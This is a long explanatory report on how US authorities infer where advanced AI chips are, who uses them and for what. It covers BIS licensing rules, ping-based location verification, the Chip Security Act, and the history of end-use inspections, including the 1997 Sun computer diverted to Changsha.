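# Inferring who uses advanced AI chips and for what: evidence for export control and strategic risk

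## What export controls need to know about a chip

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export its most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces this requirement under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods with both civil and military uses. To apply it, officials have to establish where a chip is, who controls it and what it is being used for. They can rarely see any of this directly once the chip has left the seller, so they infer it, as companies and outside researchers do, from shipping papers, company registers, site visits, network signals and cloud providers' records.

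### The hardware

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of multiplications and additions at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), a design Nvidia first sold for video games. Nvidia, an American company, dominates the market. Manufacturers typically mount eight GPUs in a server, a box that also holds ordinary processors, memory and network equipment. A cluster is a set of servers with links fast enough for thousands of chips to share one calculation. Developers need a cluster to train a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot. After training, a single server can often run the model to answer users' questions.

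Training a chatbot consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and so does much university research on protein structure and much of the software that picks out targets in radar images. In *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), BIS repeated its 2022 finding that China was using advanced chips for military planning and logistics, for autonomous systems that do signals intelligence and jamming, and for calculations in the design and testing of nuclear and hypersonic weapons. AI chips suit some of this work less well than the rest, because simulations of physical processes traditionally use 64-bit numbers, which an AI chip handles far more slowly than the shorter numbers that suffice for a language model. Still, a weapons laboratory and a bank's help desk can use the same model of chip, and an operator can move a chip from one job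 to the other by loading different software, so an inspector cannot tell from the serial number what a chip is used for.

### Destination, end user, end use

Whether an export needs a licence depends on the item's technical class and then on its destination, end user and end use, according to *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The end user is the person or organisation that finally uses the chip or its computing power, even if someone else bought it, and the end use is what the chip is for. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) sorts methods of checking compliance by these same points, because a method that settles one can be useless for the others.

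Suppose a Singaporean company owns a thousand chips in a Malaysian data centre and rents them to an AI developer in Beijing. The destination complies with the rules, because the chips are where the exporter declared they would be and BIS does not currently enforce a licence requirement for an ordinary buyer there. "End user" could mean the Singaporean company, which holds the chips, or the Beijing developer, which runs its work on them. The end use may be a shopping assistant or something else entirely, and neither ownership records nor a perfectly accurate location signal would show which. If the developer had bought the same chips through its own Malaysian subsidiary, the exporter would have needed a licence. How far US law reaches the rental is unsettled, and the section on cloud records discusses that question.

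An ordinary sale can also obscure who the end user is. Nvidia sells some chips directly to the companies that will run them, some through server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, and some through a few large distributors. Those distributors sell to what Avellar and Grunewald describe as a diffuse network of small resellers around the world. Each seller along the way may know only the next buyer.

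### The rules since 2022

The October 2022 controls covered chips that exceeded a certain processing speed and also had fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with models for the Chinese market that had slower links but nearly the same processing power. In October 2023, BIS dropped the link-speed test, set new thresholds on processing performance, and extended the licence requirement to many more countries through which chips might reach China.

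Since 17 November 2023, the October 2023 rules have also required a licence to send an advanced chip to any company headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The requirement also covers any company whose ultimate parent, the company at the top of its chain of ownership, is headquartered in one of those places. It applies wherever the buyer operates. In January 2025, BIS folded this requirement into the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, and in May it announced that it would not enforce the new scheme. Exporters asked whether the older requirement had lapsed too. BIS replied in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, that the older requirement had not lapsed.

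Press accounts treated the reply as a change in the law. The Tom's Hardware article *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* repeated a *South China Morning Post* report that Chinese AI firms had legally bought chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. One unnamed source guessed that they had bought hundreds of thousands, a figure that deserves little weight because it rests on that one person. According to BIS, those purchases had needed licences all along. This disagreement about legality matters more than the number, since it means that for about a year some sellers may have looked up a buyer's Chinese parent, found it, and shipped anyway because they believed no rule applied. BIS has left the consequences open, telling bona fide data centre operators that "until further notice" they need not stop using the chips they already had.

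Meanwhile the government had loosened the rules for China itself. In December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow sales of some advanced chips to approved Chinese customers, and on 15 January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect. Until then officials had reviewed applications to export these chips to China under a presumption of denial, refusing them unless there was a strong reason to approve. They now decide case by case for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, a powerful model one generation behind the company's Blackwell line. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and read its memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. TPP is roughly a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An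 H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

An applicant must also meet several conditions. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume shipped to customers in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test samples before export. The recipient must check who its own customers are, known as know-your-customer checks, to keep prohibited parties from using the chips over a network. The applicant must list remote users from China and seven other places.

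The easing applies only to exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. A Chinese firm's request for H200s in Shanghai is therefore considered on its merits, but a request for the same chips for its data centre in Johor, or anywhere else outside China and Macau, still faces a presumption of denial.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licensing records in November 2026 in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, about a quarter. According to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), the approvals ran from December 2025 through May 2026 and included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker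 BYD.

These entries record permission to export chips and don't show that the chips have reached China. They are labelled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes in *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that "very few" H200s had shipped, The Standard reported in *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*. In August, James (2026) described the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, and added that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside mainland China. This requirement is hard to reconcile with a rule that eases exports to China but keeps the presumption of denial for Chinese firms abroad. At the least, a licence in a Chinese company's name is weak evidence of where its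 chips are.

### How much proof, and for whom

Some of these rules apply whatever the exporter believed. Sending a controlled chip to China without a licence is a violation even if the exporter thought it was going to Taiwan. So is an unlicensed sale to an organisation on the Entity List, the BIS list of organisations that may not receive controlled US items without a licence. But the rules on end use, such as the ban on supplying items for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, mostly depend on what the exporter knew.

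Since 1996, "knowledge" under US export controls has included "reason to know" and awareness of a high probability as well as actual knowledge, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). An exporter who encounters a red flag, such as a buyer with no record in the business, must inquire before shipping. BIS also forbids "self-blinding", which means deliberately avoiding information that might reveal a problem. In July 2025 an American supplier of chip-design software agreed to pay $140 million over exports to a Chinese organisation on the Entity List. Morgan Lewis describes the penalty as the first of its kind to rest on reason to know. It also warns data centres that a customer's signed statement of end use will not outweigh other signs of a violation.

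The duty continues after the sale. Under a provision called General Prohibition 10, nobody may store, use, finance or service an item while knowing that someone has broken the export rules in connection with it. A data centre that learns its servers were smuggled would therefore break the rules by continuing to use them, even if it had no part in the smuggling. According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what a reseller does unless they had knowledge of the reseller's intentions. The reseller remains liable, but it may be a small foreign company that a US subpoena cannot reach in practice.

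To add an organisation to the Entity List under section 744.11 of the EAR, a committee of officials from several departments needs reasonable cause to believe, from specific facts, that the organisation has taken part in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a "significant risk" of doing so. BIS warned in its 2025 guidance that it may list foreign companies for training AI models that could support Chinese military intelligence or weapons programmes, even if the companies have broken no rule.

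A criminal conviction requires the strongest evidence. Prosecutors must convince a jury beyond reasonable doubt that a particular defendant wilfully broke the law. BIS can also bring an administrative case, where it must show only that a violation is more likely than not.

A buyer's date of incorporation illustrates these standards. If a company was formed a few weeks after the October 2022 controls and immediately began ordering restricted chips, an exporter has reason to stop and ask questions. Officials considering an Entity List addition might weigh the date along with other facts, but no jury would convict on the date alone. In August 2025, the US Justice Department charged two people over ALX Solutions, a California company formed 20 days after the licence requirement. The complaint relied on much more than the date. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, it alleged false product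 classifications, payments from companies in China that were not the listed buyers, and a failed check on a supposed customer in Singapore.

A procurement notice in which a Chinese military university asks for a named Nvidia chip may be good evidence for putting the university on a restricted-party list, even if it gives no evidence about who sold the chip.

### Strategic risk

Besides catching violators, a government wants to count chips to learn how much computing power a rival country has and whether that country's armed forces could use it. For this purpose, a lawfully licensed H200 matters as much as a smuggled one.

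The January 2026 rule addresses both particular users, through its know-your-customer condition, and a national total, through its cap at half of US shipments. BIS justified the rule's conditions partly by the aim of keeping a destination country's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. Information about individual companies such as Tencent or Alibaba could not show whether that aim has been met.

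What a government needs to measure depends on its goal, and Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, find that US policy has not settled on one. They ask whether Washington means to cap Chinese capability, slow its growth, or merely shape the conditions under which it develops. If the goal is a cap, China's total supply of chips matters and the identity of each user hardly does. The reverse is true if Washington only wants to keep chips from the military. Tang and Tran cite estimates that the H200 policy would let Chinese buyers acquire just under a million chips, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were likely to make in 2026. They add that Beijing approves imports selectively, so it has as much influence over the actual number as Washington does.

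Military access is harder to assess than quantity. All four companies that Reuters singled out in the November records are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, a label that Tencent and Alibaba have rejected. Being on the list does not by itself bar an export, and BIS approved the sales. Tang and Tran argue that China's policy of military-civil fusion, which promotes the sharing of technology between civil and defence organisations, blurs the civil-military distinction on which end-use conditions depend, and that verifying end use inside China is "structurally very difficult". Their argument has merit, but if every commercial cluster in China counts as a military asset because the state could requisition it, officials deciding on individual licences cannot use that to distinguish one company from another. They still need evidence of each company's military ties and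 of the work it actually does.

The strategic question is easier to answer in one respect, because an estimate of China's total computing power can be wrong by a fifth and still help a defence planner. A prosecutor, however, needs to know what happened to particular servers, and a conviction over two hundred of them would barely change the planner's estimate.

### The means available to BIS

BIS has had to answer these questions with a small staff. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that the bureau's funding roughly doubled between fiscal years 2013 and 2024 and its funded positions rose from 403 to 585, but that it had no long-term workforce plan. In its fiscal 2026 budget request, BIS (2025) reported 26 cases and 19 leads per enforcement agent and asked for $303 million, but Congress gave it $235 million.

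The staff shortage is most acute abroad, where the chips are. According to an amendment before the House Rules Committee (2026), BIS had only 11 export control officers in foreign regions as of 2025, and dozens of countries had no officer assigned to them. In fiscal 2024 those officers carried out a little over 1,400 end-use checks, which are visits to confirm who has an item and how they use it. BIS processed more than 45,000 licence applications in 2024, or about 32 for every check. These checks and applications cover every kind of controlled product, from machine tools to chemicals. The chips that BIS approved for China in six months would alone fill about 110,000 servers, at eight chips per server.

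The administration has asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in fiscal 2027, nearly double the 2026 figure, including about $255 million for enforcement, as Torres (2026) reports in *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. The request would add 290 agents and raise the number of officers abroad from 25 to more than 65, according to the law firm Sheppard Mullin in *More Guards, No Guides*. The figure of 25 is well above the 11 in the amendment and may include unfilled posts.

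Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even the full sum would close the gap, partly because BIS's technology is out of date. They conclude that the most workable checks for now are those that private companies can carry out alongside BIS. Much of the information needed already exists outside the government. Exporters keep order files and end-use statements, cloud providers meter their customers' usage to bill them, and anyone who knows the language can read a foreign company register or a published tender.

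## Location signals from the chip itself

An AI chip can also provide evidence of its own location. When a computer replies to a message over the internet, the delay limits how far away the computer can be, because no signal travels faster than light. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed that regulators use this limit to check on exported chips. The method is called delay-based or ping-based location verification. A ping is a short message sent only to time the reply.

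GPS is an alternative that can be accurate to about three metres, but a receiver needs an unobstructed signal from the sky, which it may not get inside a data centre. The receiver also calculates and reports its own position, so the verifier has to trust the report. Faking a GPS signal can cost as little as $200, according to IAPS. Measuring delay locates a chip much less precisely, with an error of 10 to 1,000 km depending on the technique, but it is harder to fake, and knowing the country is often enough for export controls.

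### From a delay to a distance

The check uses a landmark, a server whose exact position the verifier knows. The landmark sends the chip a challenge containing a random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with a secret key its manufacturer built into it, and the landmark stops the clock when the signed reply arrives. The landmark then checks the signature against the certificate the manufacturer issued for that chip.

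Engineers call this proof of identity "attestation", and recent Nvidia chips already use it for another purpose. A customer who rents a chip in someone else's data centre can use it to confirm that the chip is genuine and is running in a protected mode that keeps the operator from reading the customer's data. In a location check, the signature prevents the owner from having a different machine answer in the chip's place, and the random number prevents anyone from preparing the reply in advance. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that someone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location.

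The signal has to cover the distance twice, once in each direction, which gives the formula:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond (ms). If a landmark in Singapore receives a valid reply 2 ms after querying a chip, the signal has travelled at most 400 km there and back, so the chip is at most 200 km away. That radius covers Singapore, southern Malaysia and part of Sumatra. A reply over fibre from the Chinese island of Hainan, nearly 2,000 km away, would need almost 20 ms, and one from mainland China would need longer.

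A fast reply can rule China out, but a slow one doesn't show that the chip is there. If the answer takes 40 ms, the chip could be anywhere within 4,000 km, which includes a large part of China and also the building next door. The delay may come from a long cable route, a congested network, or a chip that is slow to sign. Every millisecond the chip spends on its signature adds 100 km to the limit. A smuggler in China gains nothing by adding delay, since this only widens the area in which the chip might be.

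### Running the check on many chips

A follow-up document, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, describes a procedure an operator could use to apply this principle. Several landmarks each measure the round-trip time to the same chip, typically 20 times in a row, and keep the shortest reading, because congestion can lengthen a round trip but cannot make it shorter than the signal's travel time. Each landmark's shortest reading gives a circle around it, and the chip should lie where the circles overlap.

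The speed of light in fibre sets a generous limit on how far away a chip can be, since real cables bend and routers add delay. Landmarks can tighten this limit by pinging one another over known distances and fitting a curve of distance against delay, though about 5 per cent of the measured pairs are farther apart than the curve allows. Investigators should keep the two limits separate, because a reply that excludes China even at the full speed of light in fibre supports a conclusion based almost entirely on physics, while one that excludes it only under the fitted curve also relies on the network behaving as it usually does.

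The size of the circles depends on the number of landmarks and on the local network. Researchers have located machines to within about 100 km in Europe, using 80 landmarks, and with similar precision in the United States, using 450. Those results may not carry over to every country that imports chips. Where networks are less developed, internet providers sometimes route domestic traffic through another country, which makes a nearby chip look distant. Verifying location near a border also requires more precision. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest, so a landmark on the Taiwanese side would need a reply in less than about 1.3 ms to exclude the opposite coast. The follow-up *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends dense landmark coverage there and says that accuracy in the permitted countries still needs testing.

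Most GPUs cannot run the exchange with the landmarks themselves, so an ordinary processor in the same server runs it and relays the GPU's signed messages. The design must prevent that processor from copying the GPU's key or producing signatures on its own. Otherwise, the check will locate a server that may no longer contain the chip. The chip's owner must also open the firewall to the landmarks. A single odd reading may come from a temporary network fault, so the document advises comparing measurements over hours or days before flagging a chip as suspicious.

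All this would cost little compared with the chip trade. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that new firmware, the low-level software built into the chip, would cost under $1 million to develop, and that the network of landmark servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. They credit both figures to Brass and Aarne, although the summary of the IAPS report gives less than $1 million for setting up a scheme and maintaining it for several years. The higher estimate is safer for planning because so much depends on having many landmarks in the right places. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* mentions a reported deal in which more than 8,000 AI chips were worth $300 million, or around $37,000 each. At that price, even the top figure of $12.5 million would buy fewer than 350 chips. The estimates leave out the investigators needed to follow up each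 suspicious reading, and BIS is short of investigators.

In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026), Jacob Feldgoise describes how he and other researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared ping-based checks with the alternatives. They found that only ping-based checks and physical inspections were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different costs and detection rates, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. The simulation can't show how many smuggled chips a real system would catch, but the ranking is fairly robust because it held across so many combinations of assumptions. Feldgoise still spoke of "serious limitations" and wanted inspections as a supplement, especially for following up suspicious results.

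### The H100 prototype and Nvidia's software

Avellar and Grunewald report that engineers have already built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100, the predecessor of the H200. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, Dorsey (2026) cites the demonstration as a reason to legislate. The demonstration is good evidence that a chip already on the market can take part in such a check, but much weaker evidence of how well the check would work against an owner determined to defeat it.

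In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor how their chips are performing across data centres and that could also indicate which country the chips are in. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, adds that Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not say whether the technology could prevent smuggling. According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own location verification, starting with Blackwell chips, based on the communication delay between a chip and servers run by Nvidia. As of September 2026, they still described this as work in progress.

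Customers choose whether to install the software, which limits its value as evidence. An operator who intends to send servers to China can decline to install it, but so can an honest operator who sees no need for it. Nobody can therefore infer much from its absence.

If every exported chip had to respond to location checks, officials would have reason to investigate any that stopped responding. They would need to know how often this happens for innocent reasons. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, where staff physically replaced about 0.45 per cent of the chips per year. At that rate, an operator with 10,000 chips would replace about 45 a year. If 500 of them stopped responding in the same week, hardware faults would be unlikely to be the cause, but a power cut or a new firewall setting might be.

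### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some form of check. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, the original bill would have required advanced AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export and exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the Commerce Department to explore using location verification to keep chips out of countries of concern. Cotton (2025) quoted the plan in an October letter to the Commerce Secretary and proposed testing the technology in Malaysia, perhaps with faster customs clearance for shipments that carried it.

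The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version unanimously in March 2026. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, opposed the bill and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in private that the company could track its chips. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster said they "never put anything in writing", and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions. Foster's account is weak evidence by itself, but the H100 prototype and Nvidia's own development work both support it. It is now hard to argue that the basic technique is infeasible, though whether it works for millions of chips is still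 unknown.

The committee's text leaves the choice of technique to the Commerce Department. Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, quotes the main provisions in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. A chip security mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic on-site audits. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Secretary must require a mechanism that, "to the maximum extent practicable" and using techniques feasible at enactment, reliably shows whether a chip has gone to a destination of concern. Under this wording, Commerce could rely on audits without ever requiring chips to respond to pings.

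Supporters then attached the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text for fiscal 2027 on 8 December. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which relies on Bloomberg, reports that the text includes the Chip Security Act and two other bills on exports of chips and chipmaking machines, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act. According to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), the defence bill was due to go to the House Rules Committee on 9 December and then to final votes in both chambers. Bloomberg expected Congress to finish within days. As of 9 December the Chip Security Act was not law, and its final wording may differ from the committee's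 text.

### Security, trust and back doors

Some critics think the check would make chips less secure. Attestation keys sit in a trusted execution environment, a part of the chip sealed off from the rest of the machine so that sensitive work stays safe even if an attacker controls the operating system. In R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), Mark Dalton argues that giving this sealed area a path to the network would defeat its purpose. He adds that the landmarks would also attract attackers, who could flood them with traffic. CSET estimated that a global system would need 39 to 500 landmark servers.

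Dalton also reviews CSET's options of putting the signing function in software, firmware or hardware. Software is the cheapest and least secure. Hardware is the most secure but cannot help with chips already sold. CSET recommended firmware as a compromise, which Dalton regards as merely the least bad of the three. Some export-controlled chips have no trusted execution environment.

How serious the objection is depends on the design. The follow-up *Location Verification for AI Chips* describes one in which the server's CPU handles the connection and only relays what the GPU has signed, much as it does today when a cloud customer requests an attestation. This would give outsiders little new access. An attack on the landmarks would interrupt the measurements without harming any chip, and most such attacks last only hours. The new firmware is a bigger worry, because a flaw in an update that reached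 every exported chip would make all of them vulnerable at once. Dalton seems to be right that little research has weighed this danger against the benefits.

Foreign buyers may dislike even well-engineered location checks. CSIS asks whether such measures would preserve global trust in American technology. IAPS in effect replies that the checks let owners prove roughly where their chips are without permitting invasive monitoring. It also argues that reliable verification would reduce the need for restrictions on whole countries, which could help trade.

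That last argument has become more pressing, because BIS has since chosen the broader restriction. Its November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a higher risk of diversion there. Companies with American parents are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. The operator of a data centre in Kuala Lumpur might gladly accept a location check in exchange for a similar exemption. But the rule's summary includes no such option, and if the Chip Security Act passes, the operator could face both the licence requirement and the check.

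China's government has treated the idea as a threat. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied the allegation and summed up its position as "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." *The Chip Security Act*, a fact sheet from the bill's supporters, says that the bill explicitly forbids such things. The clause it quotes says only that nobody may read the bill as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", and does not prohibit one. (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside an approved area.)

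Some advocates of location checks eventually want to go further. IAPS discusses disabling or slowing chips whose location the regulator cannot verify, and the follow-up *Location Verification for AI Chips* would allow this once engineers had thoroughly tested the system. A signed reply to a ping gives nobody control over the chip, so it is not a back door in the ordinary sense. But a Chinese buyer would have to trust that a company subject to American law would not add that control in a later firmware update, and no wording in the present bill can fully remove that doubt.

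### Chips in transit and users elsewhere

A location check can begin only when the chip is in a server, switched on and connected. Before then, the chip may pass through several warehouses in several countries, and Avellar and Grunewald note that the method would not detect diversion during this period. They and IAPS both favour a central registry that records each chip's owner and expected location. Officials would then at least notice that a chip had never reported, though by that time it could have been in China for months. A chip that its owner keeps on a closed network would also fail to report, so a missing report would not prove diversion.

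A capable adversary can also manipulate the network path between the chip and the landmark to make the measured delay misleading, although IAPS expects the check to deter most adversaries from trying.

Even a correct and untampered reading shows only where a chip is, not who is using it or for what. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore. An American firm's cloud services might be running on it, or a middleman linked to China might be using it, along with many others, to train a model. The landmark would record the same 2 ms and the same valid signature in both cases. The method cannot detect Chinese developers renting a chip in a permitted country, as the follow-up *Location Verification for AI Chips* acknowledges. BIS's November rule also restricts exports to overseas data centres that remotely supply large amounts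 of computing to companies headquartered in China, and measuring distance cannot identify those data centres.

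## Inspections and hardware counts

An official who visits a data centre can find chips that are switched off, still boxed, or on a network that no landmark can reach. BIS's end-use checks are visits of this kind. Its officers make a pre-licence check to establish that the buyer is genuine, and a post-shipment verification to confirm that the goods arrived and that the buyer is using them as declared.

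### What the inspector compares

Specialists at BIS choose which shipments to check, using shipping records, licensing records and intelligence reports. Export control officers then visit the buyers, and the specialists rate the results. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) explains the ratings. "Favorable" means the buyer is complying fully with the licence and the rules. "Unfavorable" means the officer found signs of a violation, such as diversion to another user. "Unverified" means the officer could not finish the check, perhaps because the buyer refused access or had disappeared. An unverified result is weaker evidence of a violation than an unfavorable one, but after either result BIS is supposed to put the buyer on an internal watch list so that licensing staff examine its next application more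 closely.

Avellar and Grunewald describe how an inspection of an AI data centre should run. Beforehand, the company submits its export licence, its end-use statement, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks that hold the servers, and the logs that recorded their arrival. On site, the inspector counts the equipment, reads the serial numbers on a random sample of chips, and compares them with the export papers and the company's own equipment database. The inspector also takes photographs stamped with the time and place.

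The comparison is reliable only if the list is accurate. BIS's records give the total that exporters have shipped to a buyer over the years, which may differ from what should be in the building today because the buyer may have lawfully resold or moved some chips. Only data centres that BIS has approved in advance under its Validated End User programme must keep inventory logs, and they report to BIS twice a year. Even without a current list, an inspector can notice a gross mismatch, since a building with room for five hundred servers cannot contain ten thousand. Nvidia staff have counted servers in this way at the sites of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that a later section discusses.

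### The number of checks

BIS carried out about 1,000 end-use checks in 2021, 90% of them after shipment, according to *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The total rose to about 1,400 in fiscal 2024, or nearly 130 checks for each of the 11 officers abroad.

In China and Hong Kong, the numbers are smaller and vary more from year to year. The Inspector General counted 84 post-shipment verifications there in fiscal 2020, 62 in 2022, 238 in 2023 and 174 in 2024. The five-year total was 642, or about one for every 14,600 exports. That ratio understates coverage, because the export total appears to include ordinary goods that nobody would inspect.

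The auditors also found that BIS had lost track of some checks it had ordered. Its case system still listed 99 of the 642 checks as open, including 23 that officers had never carried out. Half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases with bad results, BIS had not put the Chinese party on the watch list. The case system cannot alert staff to an overdue check, and managers learned of the backlog only from the auditors. BIS accepted the recommendations and has since dealt with the 13 cases. For several years, though, a Chinese buyer's absence from the watch list was poor evidence that it had passed an inspection.

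### The Sun computer in Changsha

The United States has tried to inspect exported computers systematically before. In the 1990s it controlled "high-performance computers", which were used for aircraft design and weather forecasting as well as for simulating nuclear explosions. Officials rated them in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Under rules of January 1996, a seller needed a licence to send a machine of more than 2,000 MTOPS to a military or weapons-related buyer in any of 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. For civilian buyers in those countries, the threshold was 7,000 MTOPS. A seller whose machine fell between the two thresholds had to decide for itself which kind of buyer it had.

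In February 1997 the Californian company Sun Microsystems exported a server rated at about 2,700 MTOPS. A Hong Kong firm bought it without needing a licence and resold it to a scientific institute near Beijing, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Is China Diverting High Technology to US Foes?* That June, American officials determined that the server was at the Changsha Institute of Science and Technology, more than 1,000 km to the south. The institute, also known as the National University of Defense Technology, taught missile and rocket research. Selling this server to a civilian laboratory required no licence, so the legality of the sale depended entirely on the end user.

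In a charging letter, the Bureau of Export Administration (2002), as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was then called, alleged that a Sun subsidiary had caused its investigators to receive a false statement that gave the end user as "China Scientific Inst." and the end use as "city electricity". Sun and two subsidiaries later paid $291,000 to settle this and other charges, including one over two servers for the Egyptian army, according to BIS's *Sun Microsystems, Inc. Settles Charges over Unlicensed Exports* (2003). In its settlement agreement, one subsidiary neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

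China did not allow American inspection visits at the time, so the discovery must have come from other information. William Reinsch, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, said the case showed the system worked. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Guess Who's Misusing a Computer?* objected that officials had looked for the machine only after congressional committees asked them to. China regarded the purchase as legal but agreed in September 1997 to send the computer back, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group.

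### A visit for every computer

Congress responded with a provision in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 1998. Exporters had to notify Commerce before selling a machine of more than 2,000 MTOPS to any of the 50 countries, and Commerce had to visit every such machine after shipment. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined the first year's results in *Export Controls* (1999).

| Destination | Computers exported | Visits completed |
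|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 |
| Israel | 82 | 42 |
| Russia | 33 | 21 |
| India | 29 | 20 |
| Other countries | 55 | 20 |
| Total | 390 | 104 |

Commerce had visited about half of the machines outside China and almost none inside it. China would not allow checks on the 105 machines that exporters had shipped there before June 1998, when Beijing first agreed to visits. Another 82 lacked a Chinese end-user certificate, which the agreement required but American rules did not yet make exporters obtain.

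The agreement itself gave the United States little. *Export Controls* (Johnson, 2000), GAO's testimony to the Senate, describes China's terms. American requests for a check were not binding. A Chinese ministry would carry out any check, and American officials could attend only if invited. Checks had to take place within six months of the computer's arrival, so the owner could move it after that without risk of an inspector noticing.

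All 104 completed visits were favourable. Another check, still unfinished, had found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user. Visits could therefore expose a diversion, at least where the host government permitted them. Commerce complained that the visits took staff away from investigations and would soon become impossible as computers grew faster and cheaper. GAO replied that Commerce had offered no analysis to support this. Commerce's prediction looks more plausible now that BIS approves hundreds of thousands of chips for China.

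### Seeing a computer and knowing its use

Commerce instructed inspectors on these visits to get the machine's serial number and to find out whether the owner had upgraded it, whether anyone had remote access and for what purpose, and whether security at the site seemed too strict for a commercial business. Inspectors were also to look for signs of military ownership or of weapons work.

GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) reported that the visits established only that the computer was there. Officials from the Department of Energy's laboratories, whose scientists used such computers themselves, told GAO that it was easy to conceal what a machine was doing. The inspectors had no specialist training in computers. GAO thought experts could examine a computer's use properly by going through its internal data, but that this would be costly and intrusive. Some export licences allowed the government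 to read a computer's logs, visit at short notice or monitor the machine remotely, but Commerce officials said that they no longer reviewed logs and had never used the other two powers.

This limitation matters even more for rented AI chips. The computer in Changsha was suspicious because of its address, but a missile institute can now rent chips that sit in an ordinary commercial building.

GAO returned to the subject in *Export Controls* (2004), this time covering all dual-use goods. From fiscal 2000 to 2002, Commerce checked 428 of the 7,680 licences it had approved for countries of concern, or about 6 per cent. It rated 82 per cent of the checks favourable, but in 62 of those no agent had seen the item. Some agents had visited only the importer's office and accepted its word about the customers. In other cases, the goods were portable and had been taken elsewhere, such as thermal cameras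 that a Russian company was demonstrating around the country.

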